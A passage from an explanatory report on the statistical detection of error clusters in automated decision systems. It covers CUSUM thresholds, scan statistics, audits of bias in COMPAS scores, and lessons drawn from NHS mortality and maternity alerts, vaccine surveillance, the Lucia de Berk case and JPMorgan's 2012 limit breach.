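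| *β* | All refused applicants report | Applicants with low debts report more | Applicants with high debts report more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 519 | 638 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,073 | 1,542 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 2,714 | 4,157 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 9,977 | 16,425 | 4,629 |

In one of the 100 runs behind the figure of 16,425, the test had still not flagged anyone after 40,000 reports.

The number of reports needed rises steeply because, as a rule of thumb, it is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between a group's actual share of reports and the limit. If a group files twice as many reports as its size suggests, raising *β* from 1.2 to 1.8 shrinks that gap from 0.8 to 0.2 times the group's size. A gap a quarter as large requires about 16 times as many reports. In the simulation where everyone who was refused a loan filed a report, the increase was 19-fold.

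A higher *β* picks out more serious cases. In that simulation, the first group flagged had an average relative risk of 1.65 when *β* was 1.2, and 1.89 when it was 1.8. The formal bound guaranteed much less. The largest value of *ρ*<sub>G</sub>/*ρ* in any group was 2.3, so the bound at *β* = 1.8 was 1.8 ÷ 2.3, or 0.78, which is too low to show that the group was worse off than average. Calculating the 2.3 required the full data, so an administrator who had only reports would have had to guess it.

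A fast alarm can also be misleading. When applicants with high debts reported more, the counting test with the approximate margin flagged a group after an average of 271 reports at *β* = 1.6. But the relative risk in the flagged groups averaged only 1.05, so the alarms mostly reflected who had reported.

Real reporters may behave differently from all three simulations. Dai and colleagues' loan database is still hypothetical, and they write in their later paper on pooled reports that, as far as they know, public reporting systems of this kind are not in mainstream use for AI systems.

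### Small groups, large groups and everyone

Small groups are a problem for any such test, because they produce few reports. Suppose three groups of different sizes each file three times as many reports as their size suggests, and the administrator tests 29 groups with *β* = 2 and *α* = 10 per cent. Even with the best possible fixed stake, the betting test needs roughly these numbers:

| Group's share of people | Its share of reports | All reports needed | Reports from the group |
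|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 200 | 60 |
| 1% | 3% | 2,600 | 77 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 26,000 | 78 |

The test needs nearly the same amount of evidence from each group, but the smallest group takes about 130 times as long as the largest to supply it. The test will therefore usually detect a fault that affects a majority ethnic group long before an equally harmful one that affects a small minority.

An extreme fault is easier to find. If a group with 0.1 per cent of the people files 5 per cent of the reports, the test needs only about 170 reports, nine of them from the group. A wrong rule in software can easily produce a fault this extreme, because it may get every case of one type wrong. The test can find the fault only if the listed groups include that type of case. Dai and colleagues point out that groups need not be demographic, and give the example of people who received the same batch of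 a medicine. An insurer could list software versions, data suppliers and reasons for refusal. Each of these groups corresponds to something that could go wrong, so a few dozen of them would probably reveal more faults than thousands of combinations of age, sex and postcode.

With *β* at 2, the test can never flag a group that contains more than half of all customers, because the group's share of the reports cannot exceed 100 per cent. If a fault affects 60 per cent of customers and those customers file every report, they are overrepresented by a factor of only 1.67.

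A fault that affects everyone equally leaves every group's share unchanged, so the administrator also needs to test the total against past counts, for example with a CUSUM.

The test also requires the size of every group. An operator can count each group from its own decisions, but a charity that collects complaints about a bank may not know how many of the bank's customers are under 25. It could use census figures, but if the bank mainly serves students, under-25s would look overrepresented among the complaints just because more of the bank's customers are young.

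### Scan statistics

A monitor can also search for the affected group instead of listing candidates. Epidemiologists use scan statistics this way to look for an area where a disease is unusually common. Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, developed the best-known version. It moves a window of varying size across the map, scores every area the window covers, and keeps the highest score.

Neill and Moore explain why this can work better than testing each place alone: a slight excess in several neighbouring places may be convincing only when someone adds them together. Suppose six neighbouring benefit offices each expect 10 reversals in a month and each have 15. An office with no fault reaches 15 in about 8 per cent of months, so none of the six would attract attention. One of their scores, written as a logarithm, is

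$$C\ln\frac{C}{B}-(C-B),$$

where *C* is the number of reversals in the area and *B* is the number expected, provided *C* is the larger. The six offices together have 90 reversals where the agency expected 60, which scores 6.5. A single office with 20 reversals scores only 3.9, even though its count looks more alarming in a table.

The highest of thousands of scores will be fairly high even if nothing is wrong. To allow for this, the monitor creates perhaps 999 artificial months with no cluster, searches each in the same way, and records the highest score from each. If the real month's highest score ranks among the top 50 of all 1,000, the result is significant at the 5 per cent level. Because the artificial months go through the same search, the comparison accounts for the number of areas and how much they overlap. A Bonferroni correction would treat two nearly identical areas as two separate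 chances of a false alarm.

*A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) describes a method that estimates the expected number of cases in each area from the cases alone, without needing to know how many people live there. If an office usually has 4 per cent of an agency's reversals and the agency has 300 this month, the office's expected count is about 12. An outsider could use this method with only the date and office of each reversal.

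They tested it on a year of visits to New York emergency departments for diarrhoea, using only the data available on each day. The search covered areas up to 5 kilometres in radius and periods of one to seven days. The strongest signal based on patients' home addresses came on 9 February 2002, when 17 postal areas had 63 cases in two days, compared with about 35 expected. Chance would produce a signal that strong once in five and a half years of daily searches. A sharp citywide increase followed. Because the method adjusts for each day's total, it could not have detected a rise that began everywhere at once, but this outbreak appeared first in one part of the city.

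When the researchers first used the method, missing hospital data caused several highly significant false signals. Missing appeal data could easily cause the same problem. If one tribunal office doesn't send its monthly file, every other office's share of the recorded reversals goes up.

Kulldorff's original statistic compares the rate inside an area with the rate outside it, so it also misses a uniform increase. The formula above avoids this weakness by comparing counts with those predicted from past data. If reversals double at all 50 offices, the whole agency scores 193. Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, added artificial outbreaks to four real sets of health data. Kulldorff's statistic was very poor at detecting outbreaks that affected more than two thirds of the places, although it was better than the alternative at finding small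 ones where daily counts were high. Neill recommends comparing with past counts if large outbreaks matter. He also found that judging scores against artificial data sets did not improve detection and could cause many false alarms, so he prefers to use scores from earlier days when there are enough of them.

SaTScan is a widely used program for this kind of search. Kulldorff wrote its first versions at the US National Cancer Institute (NCI). According to NCI's *SaTScan™* page, one of the program's purposes is to check whether reported disease clusters are statistically significant.

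### Subset scanning

Most software faults affect groups of people that a circle on a map would describe poorly, such as customers of three insurance brokers in different cities who use the same form. Subset scanning, which Neill developed, searches for clusters in any combination of places or characteristics.

Fifty offices can be combined in about a million billion ways, but for suitable scores a monitor has to check only 50 combinations. It ranks the offices by how far their counts exceed expectations, then scores the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. Neill proved that one of these combinations must have the highest score. *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) lists uses of the method in disease surveillance, clinical trials and tests of predictive models.

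If people differ in several characteristics, the search refines the group by one characteristic at a time. It might find the best set of ages, then the best set of regions for those ages, and then return to the ages. The search can stop at a group that is good but not the best, so the monitor repeats it from several random starting points.

Zhang and Neill applied this to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They had data on 6,172 defendants, including whether each one reoffended within two years. The score underestimated the risk for people with more than five previous offences, predicting that 60 per cent would reoffend when 72 per cent did. It overestimated the risk for people with no previous offences, predicting 38 per cent when 29 per cent reoffended.

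After correcting for this, they searched again and found a group of 202 women charged with minor offences. The corrected model predicted that 38 per cent would reoffend, but only 21 per cent did. Few people would have thought to list this group, since it includes only women who scored 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. The result passed a test that allowed for the size of the search, but there is no obvious reason for a fault to affect women who scored 6 and not those who scored 7, so chance may partly explain which scores were included.

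In their lending example, a credit-risk model predicted that 90 per cent of one group of 825 borrowers would fall seriously behind on payments, but only 79 per cent did. These borrowers had used a relatively large share of their credit limits and had been late on payments by varying lengths of time. They made up 470 of the 496 borrowers that the model ranked as the riskiest 1 per cent, but only 286 after a correction for the overestimate. If a lender automatically refused the riskiest 1 per cent, the correction would have replaced more than a third of the people it refused.

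*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) extended the method to compare part of a protected group with similar people outside it. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled 44 per cent of Black men as high risk, compared with 19 per cent of other men. Among all defendants who did not reoffend, the figures were 42 per cent for Black defendants and 20 per cent for others, so the search found a gap only slightly larger than the one already visible in the totals. Older and younger defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates overall, but the search found that men aged 25 or over with no more than five previous offences reoffended less often than younger men with similar records and scores.

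The result also depended on what counted as an error. The method found a strong bias against Black men when it compared the scores of people who had not reoffended, but no significant racial bias when it compared how often people with the same score reoffended. A monitor of benefit decisions would have to make a similar choice, for example between measuring the share of eligible people whom the system refuses and the share of its refusals that are wrong.

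Both studies had true outcomes for everyone in the data, which no appeal system can provide. A monitor could run the same search on a random audit, but an audit of 400 files would include only about four from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the caseload. It could also search appeals, using each case's baseline reversal rate as the prediction and the actual result as the outcome. This would find groups that win unusually often, but a group's high success rate may just mean that its members appeal only when they have a very strong case.

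A search also tends to exaggerate the errors it finds, because it picks the group with the highest score, and that score reflects chance as well as any real fault. Zhang and Neill searched half of a data set and checked the groups they found in the other half, where the errors were in the same direction but smaller. The monitor should therefore test a group found this way on new cases. Because this test covers only one group, the betting threshold at *α* = 10 per cent is 2.3, however many combinations the monitor searched before.

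## The balance between false alarms and missed failures

Every method of searching for clusters requires a choice about how much evidence to wait for before raising an alarm. With the same data, the only way to have fewer false alarms is to take longer to detect real faults.

The insurer's CUSUM, set up to detect a rise in the reversal rate from 20 to 40 per cent, shows how this exchange works.

| Threshold | Detection delay, in appeals | Average run between false alarms: guaranteed minimum | Average run between false alarms: rough estimate |
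|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38 | 55 | 850 |
| 5 | 48 | 148 | 2,400 |
| 6 | 57 | 403 | 6,700 |
| 7 | 67 | 1,097 | 18,000 |

The delay is again estimated by dividing the threshold by 0.105, which slightly overestimates it. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that with a threshold of *h*, the average run before a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least *e*<sup>h</sup> appeals. At a threshold of 4, that is little more than a month's appeals. The real run is much longer, because the bound counts every appeal as a separate chance of a false alarm, whereas one stretch of bad luck usually covers many appeals.

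Each extra point on the threshold makes false alarms roughly 2.7 times rarer but delays the detection of a real fault by about ten appeals. Raising the threshold from 4 to 7 would give this insurer a false alarm about every 30 years instead of every year and a half. It would then take 29 more appeals, or about two and a half weeks longer, to notice a real fault.

A better calculation would not remove the trade-off. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that in 1971 he proposed fixing a minimum average run between false alarms and then finding the method with the shortest worst-case delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) compares the CUSUM with rival methods that have the same average run between false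 alarms. Some detect the fault sooner for many possible starting dates, but none has a shorter worst-case delay. To get both substantially fewer false alarms and substantially shorter delays, the insurer needs better data, such as audit results as well as appeals.

### From appeals to people

Two and a half weeks matter because most people harmed by a fault never appeal. Suppose the fault refuses people who should have been paid, 2 per cent of all refused people appeal, and everyone harmed by the fault who appeals wins. The 38 appeals before an alarm at threshold 4 then represent 1,900 refusals, and the 67 at threshold 7 represent 3,350.

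The fault caused only some of those refusals. If a quarter of the appeals come from people it has harmed, and the rest succeed 20 per cent of the time as before, the overall reversal rate is 40 per cent. So when the alarm sounds, the fault has harmed about 475 people at threshold 4 and about 840 at threshold 7. If only 1 per cent of refused people appealed, both numbers would double.

These figures assume that the insurer decides each appeal immediately. At 50 appeals a month, it refuses 2,500 people a month, 625 of them because of the fault. If appeals take three months to decide, the fault harms another 1,875 people while they are pending. Deciding appeals one month sooner would therefore spare more people than lowering the threshold from 7 to 4.

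### What each mistake costs

The most obvious drawback of a false alarm is the work of investigating it. Someone has to read files, question the software team and perhaps contact customers. If the operator switches the software off in the meantime to protect claimants, new claims pile up, and people who were about to receive money have to wait for it.

False alarms also make staff less likely to believe the next alarm. Suppose staff dismiss half of all alarms, and the sum restarts from zero after each alarm. During a real fault, it then takes two alarms on average before anyone acts. At threshold 4, that takes about 76 appeals, which is more than it takes at threshold 7 if staff act on every alarm.

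A missed failure keeps harming new people and prolongs the harm to those already affected. If a fault cuts off benefits for the same number of people each week, doubling the delay in detecting it doubles both the number of people without money and the average time they have been without it, so the total number of weeks without money quadruples. The delay at threshold 7 is about 1.8 times the delay at threshold 4, which makes the total time without money about three times as long.

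The harm can also get worse from week to week. A family may cover the first missed payment from savings, miss the rent after the second and lose its home after the sixth. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* describes a penalty for delay that grows exponentially, which suits cases where the effects multiply. A different setting of the same formula makes the penalty level off, which might suit a case where someone loses a social-media account, opens a new one a week later and then hardly notices the loss.

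### A simple cost rule

An operator can compare two thresholds by adding up what it expects each to cost in a year:

$$\text{yearly cost}=F\,c_F+q\,d\,m\,c_H$$

*F* is the number of false alarms a year, and *c*<sub>F</sub> is the cost of each. *q* is the number of faults a year, *d* is the delay measured in appeals, *m* is the number of people harmed for each appeal of delay, and *c*<sub>H</sub> is the monetary value of the harm to each person. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) applies similar reasoning to attacks on computer-controlled physical systems, where the expected damage depends on how quickly the defender detects an attack.

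A hypothetical benefits agency and social-media company each decide 600 appeals a year and monitor them with the CUSUM above. The remaining figures are illustrative assumptions. Each operator has one fault every two years, a false alarm costs £20,000, and 12.5 more people are harmed for each appeal decided before the fault is detected, as in the insurer's case. A wrongly stopped benefit does £500 of harm on average, and a wrongly suspended account does £20.

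| | Stopped benefit | Suspended account |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at threshold 4 | £133,000 | £19,000 |
| Yearly cost at threshold 7 | £210,000 | £9,000 |

The agency should prefer a threshold of 4 and the company a threshold of 7, even though their statistics are identical. The two thresholds cost the same when the average harm is about £74 a person. If any threshold can be chosen, the cheapest is a little above 3 for the agency and about 6.5 for the company.

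The least certain input is probably how often faults happen. If they happen once every four years instead of every two, the break-even harm doubles to about £148. The operator has no good way to know the rate in advance, and its own count will be too low if it has missed past faults.

An average can also hide much greater harm to some people. A baker who takes all her orders through one account could lose thousands of pounds during a suspension. The company could run a separate CUSUM with a lower threshold for business accounts, though each group would then have fewer appeals.

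Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the formula, because a later payment does not give an evicted family its home back. For decisions that can cause such harm, reversing Lorden's order makes more sense. The agency would first decide how many people it is willing to harm before an alarm, then set the threshold low enough to stay within that limit, and budget for the resulting false alarms.

### What an alarm is worth

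Even a fairly accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms if error clusters are rare. Suppose a regulator watches 200 automated decision systems, 10 of which have a cluster of errors. Its rule detects 80 per cent of clusters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound systems. On average, the rule will detect 8 clusters, miss 2 and raise 9.5 false alarms (5 per cent of 190), so only about 46 per cent of alarms will be true.

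A 5 per cent false-alarm rate means that 5 per cent of sound systems trigger an alarm, not that 95 per cent of alarms are true. Sound systems outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so even this low rate produces many false alarms. If only two of the 200 systems had a cluster, the same rule would raise an average of 1.6 true alarms and 9.9 false ones, and an alarm would have a 14 per cent chance of being true.

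*Witness Statement of Edile Mohammed Nur Murdoch* (Murdoch, 2024), submitted to the public inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital, describes a retrospective study of English family doctors that found a more extreme ratio of false alarms to real ones. Researchers applied CUSUM charts to the patient death rates of 1,009 doctors, and 12 doctors crossed the alarm threshold between 1993 and 1999. Eleven of them worked in areas with many care homes for the elderly, which explained the deaths. The twelfth was Harold Shipman, who murdered his patients, and the chart would have flagged him around 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

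The monitoring would have been well worth having even though only one alarm in 12 was true. Checking whether a doctor looks after several care homes takes little work, and it would have left investigators with one name out of more than a thousand. The chart could not have separated the true alarm from the false ones, so the system's value depended on somebody following up every alarm.

### A second stage

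For automated decisions, a good second stage is a random audit of refusals that nobody appealed, because campaigns and changes in who appeals affect its results much less.

Suppose that 5 per cent of unappealed refusals are wrong in a sound system and 15 per cent in a system with a cluster. After each alarm, the regulator draws 100 unappealed refusals and confirms the alarm if at least 10 are wrong. If the true share of wrong refusals is *p*, the chance of confirmation is

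$$\sum_{k=10}^{100}\binom{100}{k}p^k(1-p)^{100-k}.$$

This is 2.8 per cent for a sound system and 94.5 per cent for one with a cluster. Applied to the 200 systems, it gives these averages:

| Method | Clusters found, out of 10 | Sound systems wrongly flagged | Files audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals only | 8 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Audit of every system | 9.4 | 5.4 | 20,000 |
| Appeals, then audit after an alarm | 7.6 | 0.3 | 1,750 |

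With both stages, a confirmed alarm has about a 97 per cent chance of being true. The regulator misses an average of only 0.4 more clusters than it would using appeals alone, and it audits less than a tenth of the files it would have to audit to check every system. The two clusters that produced no alarm at the first stage never reach the second, so the regulator can find them only by occasionally auditing systems that have not raised an alarm.

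The regulator also has to set a threshold for the audit. If it confirmed an alarm after seven wrong refusals instead of ten, it would confirm more than 99 per cent of the true alarms it audited, but also 23 per cent of the false ones.

An audit delays the response to a fault, but often by less than a higher first threshold would. If each file takes two hours, five people can read 100 files in a week. In the insurer's case, the fault would harm about 145 more people during that week. Raising the CUSUM threshold from 4 to 7 would leave the fault undetected for another two and a half weeks, during which it would harm about 360 more people. The insurer can also protect people while it waits for the audit, for example by having staff check refusals before they take effect.

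The audit sample should come from the group that triggered the alarm, so if the alarm concerns motorcycle claims, the auditor should draw 100 motorcycle refusals. If a fault raises the share of wrong refusals in the whole caseload only from 5 to 6 per cent, a sample of 100 refusals from the whole caseload has an 8 per cent chance of confirming the alarm. If the same misread policy clause turns up in four files, the auditor has found a fault even if fewer than ten of the refusals were wrong.

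### England's hospital mortality alerts

Medicine has used alarms like these for much longer than public administration. Since 2007, a team at Imperial College London has monitored deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every general acute NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) in England. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined what happened after the alerts.

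The team set the threshold so that each chart had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in 12 months. That is very strict for one chart, but 122 groups at 154 trusts make nearly 19,000 charts. If every trust had enough patients in every group, chance alone would produce about 19 alerts a year. The system generated 860 between April 2007 and October 2016, or about 90 a year, including repeats. Chance should therefore explain only a minority of them, but the others may still come from bad data or unusually ill patients.

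Imperial sent 654 of the alerts to trusts and withheld the others, mostly because they concerned small numbers of deaths or repeated a recent alert. Cecil and colleagues then examined the records of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the national health regulator, for 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The CQC pursued 154 of these:

| Result of the trust's own investigation | Alerts | Share of those pursued |
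|---|---|---|
| Care that could be improved | 106 | 69% |
| Inaccurate coding of patients' conditions | 77 | 50% |
| Failings in care that may have affected patients' outcomes | 38 | 25% |
| No improvement needed, or only an unusual mix of patients | 20 | 13% |

An alert could fall into more than one category. The median number of sets of notes reviewed per alert was 24. A reviewer who knows that too many patients have died will probably find something in that many notes that staff could have done better, so the 69 per cent figure does not show how many alerts were true. Cecil and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison with trusts that had not raised an alert. An earlier study by other researchers found some avoidable deaths at every hospital it sampled. The 25 per cent figure is more useful to a monitor, but it depends on the trusts' own judgement of whether they had harmed patients.

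*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a related paper from the Imperial group, reports that the alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which revealed severe failings in emergency care. Nobody knows how many similar failures the system missed. Cecil and colleagues acknowledge that the strict threshold limits its sensitivity and that a trust without an alert may still have problems.

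The calculation also accounted for only a small part of the delay. After a chart crossed the threshold, a letter took a median of 15 weeks to reach the trust, and the CQC then took a median of 23 weeks from the date of the letter to close the case. A lower threshold could save some time, but sending the letter within a week would save more than three months without adding false alarms.

Trusts reported problems with care in 52 per cent of cases with repeated alerts, compared with 75 per cent of those with a single alert, although repeated alerts should in theory be stronger evidence of a lasting problem. The CQC was also less likely to pursue an alert if the trust had already had one for the same condition within a year. There were few repeated alerts, so the difference in reported problems may be due to chance, but it could also mean that people look less carefully the second time.

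### The maternity signal system

A newer English system uses a much lower threshold. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced the national rollout of the Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) that December. MOSS counts stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies born at term, since poor care during labour is a more likely cause of these than of deaths among premature babies. A CUSUM for each maternity site tests for a doubling of the national rate.

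NHS England's *Annex 4* gives MOSS's two thresholds as an average of 20 periods between false amber signals and 100 between false red ones. The periods are presumably months, because NHS England calculates expected deaths by the month. A site with nothing wrong would then get an amber signal about every 20 months and a red one about every eight years. Across the roughly 120 maternity units in England, that would be about six false amber signals and one false red signal a month.

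NHS England tells staff that an amber signal means a 95 per cent chance that the increase is real, and a red one 99 per cent. This is the same mistake as in the example of the 200 systems. If every unit were safe, all the signals would be false, whatever their stated confidence level. Staff who expect 95 per cent of amber signals to be real may stop trusting MOSS when most of their checks find nothing.

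The low threshold is still defensible because the first response takes little effort. After any signal, the unit's leaders have eight working days to check whether the labour ward is operating safely. For a red signal, someone from outside the trust must also review the check. In *Annex 5*, NHS England compares MOSS to a smoke alarm and expects some checks to be reassuring. MOSS does not adjust for ethnicity, deprivation or babies born with abnormalities, because an adjustment could hide real problems. Hospitals with specialist heart surgery for babies may therefore trigger signals more often than others.

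In the launch announcement, NHS England says that MOSS would have raised signals at four trusts that later had serious incidents, including East Kent. That is encouraging, but NHS England does not say there how many safe units would also have signalled. Murdoch, who chairs the group that developed the system, describes a test on data for every trust from 2019 to 2021. Some of the trusts that signalled were on the national support programme for struggling maternity services or joined it later, and others were not. At East Kent the sum crossed the threshold from early 2016, well before the case in November 2017 that raised concerns. The sum had also crossed the threshold in 2011, and nobody can now say whether that signal was a false alarm.

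Few live results are available yet. Oxford University Hospitals' *Perinatal Quality Oversight Model Report* (2026) records no MOSS alerts up to 30 June 2026. This is unsurprising, because with a false amber signal every 20 months, a safe site would have about a 70 per cent chance of having none in seven months. NHS England plans to publish a national report twice a year. The most useful figures to include would be the number of signals and the share of checks that found a problem.

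MOSS can also miss a failure because of what it counts. Murdoch's group ran it on data from the Countess of Chester Hospital for 2014 to 2017 and got two amber signals in 2015. But MOSS did not count most of the deaths that the inquiry was examining, because the babies were premature, so a lower threshold would not have helped detect them.

### Vaccine surveillance

Vaccine researchers use sequential tests as a quick first screen. In 2003, researchers working with the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of health care organisations that share patient data, tried the method on old records, analysing them as if they had arrived week by week. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the method readily identified the link between an early rotavirus vaccine and intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel. The network adopted the method, called rapid cycle analysis, in 2005.

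Researchers set one false-alarm allowance for the whole study and use part of it at each test. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that the amount depends on how much of the expected data has arrived and on a spending rule chosen beforehand. If the allowance is 5 per cent and the rule is proportional, the researchers will have used 1.25 percentage points once a quarter of the data has arrived.

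A signal is only the start of an investigation. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* describes monthly tests of 15 health outcomes in American children, which compared rates after vaccination with rates from 2019 and 2020. The paper describes this as a rapid screening method with limited control for other causes. The choice of baseline could easily affect the results. For example, if children caught fewer ordinary infections in 2020, a baseline from that year might make later illness look unusually common.

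Too few studies follow up their signals rigorously. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 18 rapid cycle studies, found that only a third did. The rest aimed only to detect signals, so they cannot establish how many were real. One of the better studies, published in 2023, repeated its main comparisons at the end, using people who had attended routine check-ups as the new control group and adjusting for more differences between the groups.

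Individual case reports revealed the myocarditis risk after COVID-19 vaccination before sequential tests did. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* credits case reports in Israel and the United States, and says planned rapid cycle analyses later supported the finding.

### From patients to appeals

Medical experience is a good guide to what should happen after an alarm. The hospital, maternity and vaccine systems all rely on a second look, and the Imperial alerts show how much time an organisation can lose before starting one. Murdoch lists the mandatory response as one of the main benefits of a signal system, because it prevents anyone from dismissing a signal because of personal opinion. A mandatory response would be at least as useful in a benefits agency whose managers have promised savings.

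*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* adds that near-real-time monitoring works particularly well when a new vaccine arrives, the brand changes or more people become eligible. For an operator, the equivalents are introducing a new system, updating the software and extending the system to new types of claim.

The medical false-alarm rates are harder to reuse. Hospitals record deaths whether or not families complain, and they know how many patients they treated. Appeals come only from people who know they can appeal and choose to. A chart with no alarms is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a benefits system than for a hospital, and a threshold of 0.1 per cent would be too strict where few harmed people appeal. MOSS can also compare each maternity unit with a national rate, but a country may have only one system for deciding disability benefits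 and so no others to compare it with.

Software faults are often easier to confirm than failures in medical care. Two doctors may disagree about whether faster treatment would have saved a patient, but an auditor can rerun a benefit calculation with the correct rent table and see whether the result changes.

An audit can also avoid the main weakness of the hospital reviews. The auditor could mix 100 refusals from the suspected group with 100 from before the alarm, remove the dates and give them to reviewers who do not know which are which. If the reviewers find problems in 15 of the suspected refusals and 14 of the earlier ones, the alarm was probably false, or the fault was already present when the earlier refusals were made.

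MOSS's designers originally planned to count brain-injured babies only if doctors had treated them by cooling. They switched to counting all moderate and severe cases because doctors' treatment choices could have changed the figures. Settling strong appeals before a hearing can similarly distort a reversal count, so a monitor that counts settlements as reversals should also include them in the baseline.

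## Why and how to fix thresholds before deployment

Even a sensible threshold fails its purpose if the operator chooses it after seeing the reversal counts. Reversals vary by chance, so some months will have high counts even when nothing is wrong. Someone who has seen the counts can set the threshold just below the highest one and report a cluster, or just above it and report none. The people choosing usually care about the result, because the operator wants to keep its system running and its critics may want it switched off.

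Suppose a benefit office expects 10 reversals a month and decides in advance that 18 or more will trigger an alarm. A sound system then has a 1.4 per cent chance of triggering one in any month. That figure holds only if the limit is fixed before the count is known. Otherwise, a manager could prevent every alarm by setting the limit one above the count, however bad the software is, and a critic could guarantee an alarm every month by setting the limit at the count.

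Fixing the threshold in advance also makes a response harder to avoid. If an agency has published a rule that 18 reversals lead to an audit within a week, its managers must either hold the audit or explain why they broke their own rule. Without the rule, they can delay an audit by debating whether 18 reversals is a lot.

An agency only has to set the limit before collecting the data it will be applied to, so it can still set a valid limit for next year's appeals on software that is already five years old. But it is better to set the limit before launch, when nobody knows whether the counts will be high or low and managers have no record to defend.

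### Counting after suspicion

Lucia de Berk, a Dutch children's nurse, went to prison partly because people started counting after they had begun to suspect her. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report commissioned by a section of the Royal Statistical Society, describes months of gossip at her hospital about her difficult childhood and striking personality. When a child in her care then died suddenly, the death was immediately announced as completely unexpected. Hospital officials went on to identify eight more deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious, and investigators linked her to others at two hospitals where she had worked before.

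In 2003 a Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders, and in 2004 an appeal court raised the total to seven murders and three attempts. At the first trial, a criminologist testified that the probability of so many deaths on her shifts by chance was 1 in 342 million. Statisticians later argued that it might have been as high as 1 in 25, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

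*Statistics and Serial Killer Nurses* (2021) describes a statistical case that began with three small tables. A criminologist calculated a p-value for each hospital, meaning the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing was wrong, and multiplied the three together. Multiplying them was a mistake because the product shrinks with every hospital added. A nurse with an unremarkable p-value of 50 per cent at each of ten hospitals would get a product of 1 in 1,024.

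But that mistake explains only part of the gap. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, turns 1 in 342 million into roughly 1 in 1.6 million. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the other faults Green and colleagues mention, an unrealistic model and biased data collection.

The choice of data can greatly change the result. Suppose 20 patients die on a ward in a year, four of them during the shifts of a nurse who works a fifth of all shifts. If reviewers who know nothing about her call half of the deaths suspicious, she might have been on shift for two of those ten, which matches her share of shifts. If reviewers know she is a suspect, they might count all four deaths on her shifts but only two of the other 16. She would then have been on shift for four of the six suspicious deaths, and chance alone would produce at least four of six only 1.7 per cent of the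 time.

Even honest reviewers can be influenced by a suspicion. Green and colleagues explain that a pathologist may call an unclear death a possible homicide more readily if a suspected killer was on duty, for fear of missing a victim, and less readily if another nurse was, for fear of accusing someone innocent. The suspicion then helps produce the evidence that supports it. Richard Gill, who co-wrote the report, similarly says in Leiden University's *In a normal murder case, you actually have a body* (2023) that when there is only a suspicious cluster, investigators may assume there is a murderer and look for evidence that fits.

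Reversals can also be counted in ways that make errors appear to rise or fall. Suppose an agency reverses 100 refusals before a software update and 100 after it. In each set, 20 reversals are clearly due to software errors, 40 are clearly due to new evidence, and 40 could be either. A critic who attributes the unclear cases to the software only in the second set will find that errors rose from 20 to 60. An operator who does so only in the first set will find that they fell from 60 to 20.

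The agency therefore has to fix its definitions as well as its limit. Green and colleagues recommend that pathologists judge whether a death is suspicious before they learn whether the suspect had access to the patient. Similarly, the person who records the reason for a reversal should not know which version of the software made the decision.

Even a threshold fixed in advance would not have protected de Berk from a poor baseline. The hospital had decided to move babies with genetic defects from intensive care to her ward at about the time deaths there rose. An honest count against the old death rate might have raised an alarm, and the right response would have been to ask what had changed. In the 1988 trial of Jane Bolding, an American nurse, an expert put the odds of so many cardiac arrests occurring by chance at 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the figures "failed to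 supply the missing link" between her and a crime.

Raising an alarm about software requires less caution than accusing a nurse of murder. Very few nurses kill their patients, whereas faulty updates are common, so equally strong statistical evidence is more likely to indicate a real fault than a real murder. A false alarm also leads only to an unnecessary audit, while a false accusation can send an innocent person to prison.

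### Moving the limit after crossing it

The American bank JPMorgan Chase did the reverse in 2012, as the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). One of the bank's units had built up a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The bank limited such risks using value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day.

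In January the unit's trades pushed the whole bank over its $125 million risk limit for several days. Senior managers approved a temporary limit of $140 million. At the end of the month the unit switched to a new model that cut its estimated risk by about half, which ended the breach without the unit having to sell anything. The unit then took on more risk. In May the bank found errors in the new model and returned to the old one, and it eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on the trades.

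Work on the new model had begun the year before, so hiding the breach can't have been the only reason for it. Some people at the bank thought the old model overstated the risk, and replacing it with a better one would have been legitimate. But nobody could tell from the lower figure whether the risk had been overstated before or was being understated now.

The bank had set its limit in advance, but this did not help because the people who crossed it could get both the limit and the measurement changed. A benefits agency could do the same by raising its threshold from 18 reversals to 25, or by no longer counting reversals due to oral evidence.

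### Setting a limit without a baseline

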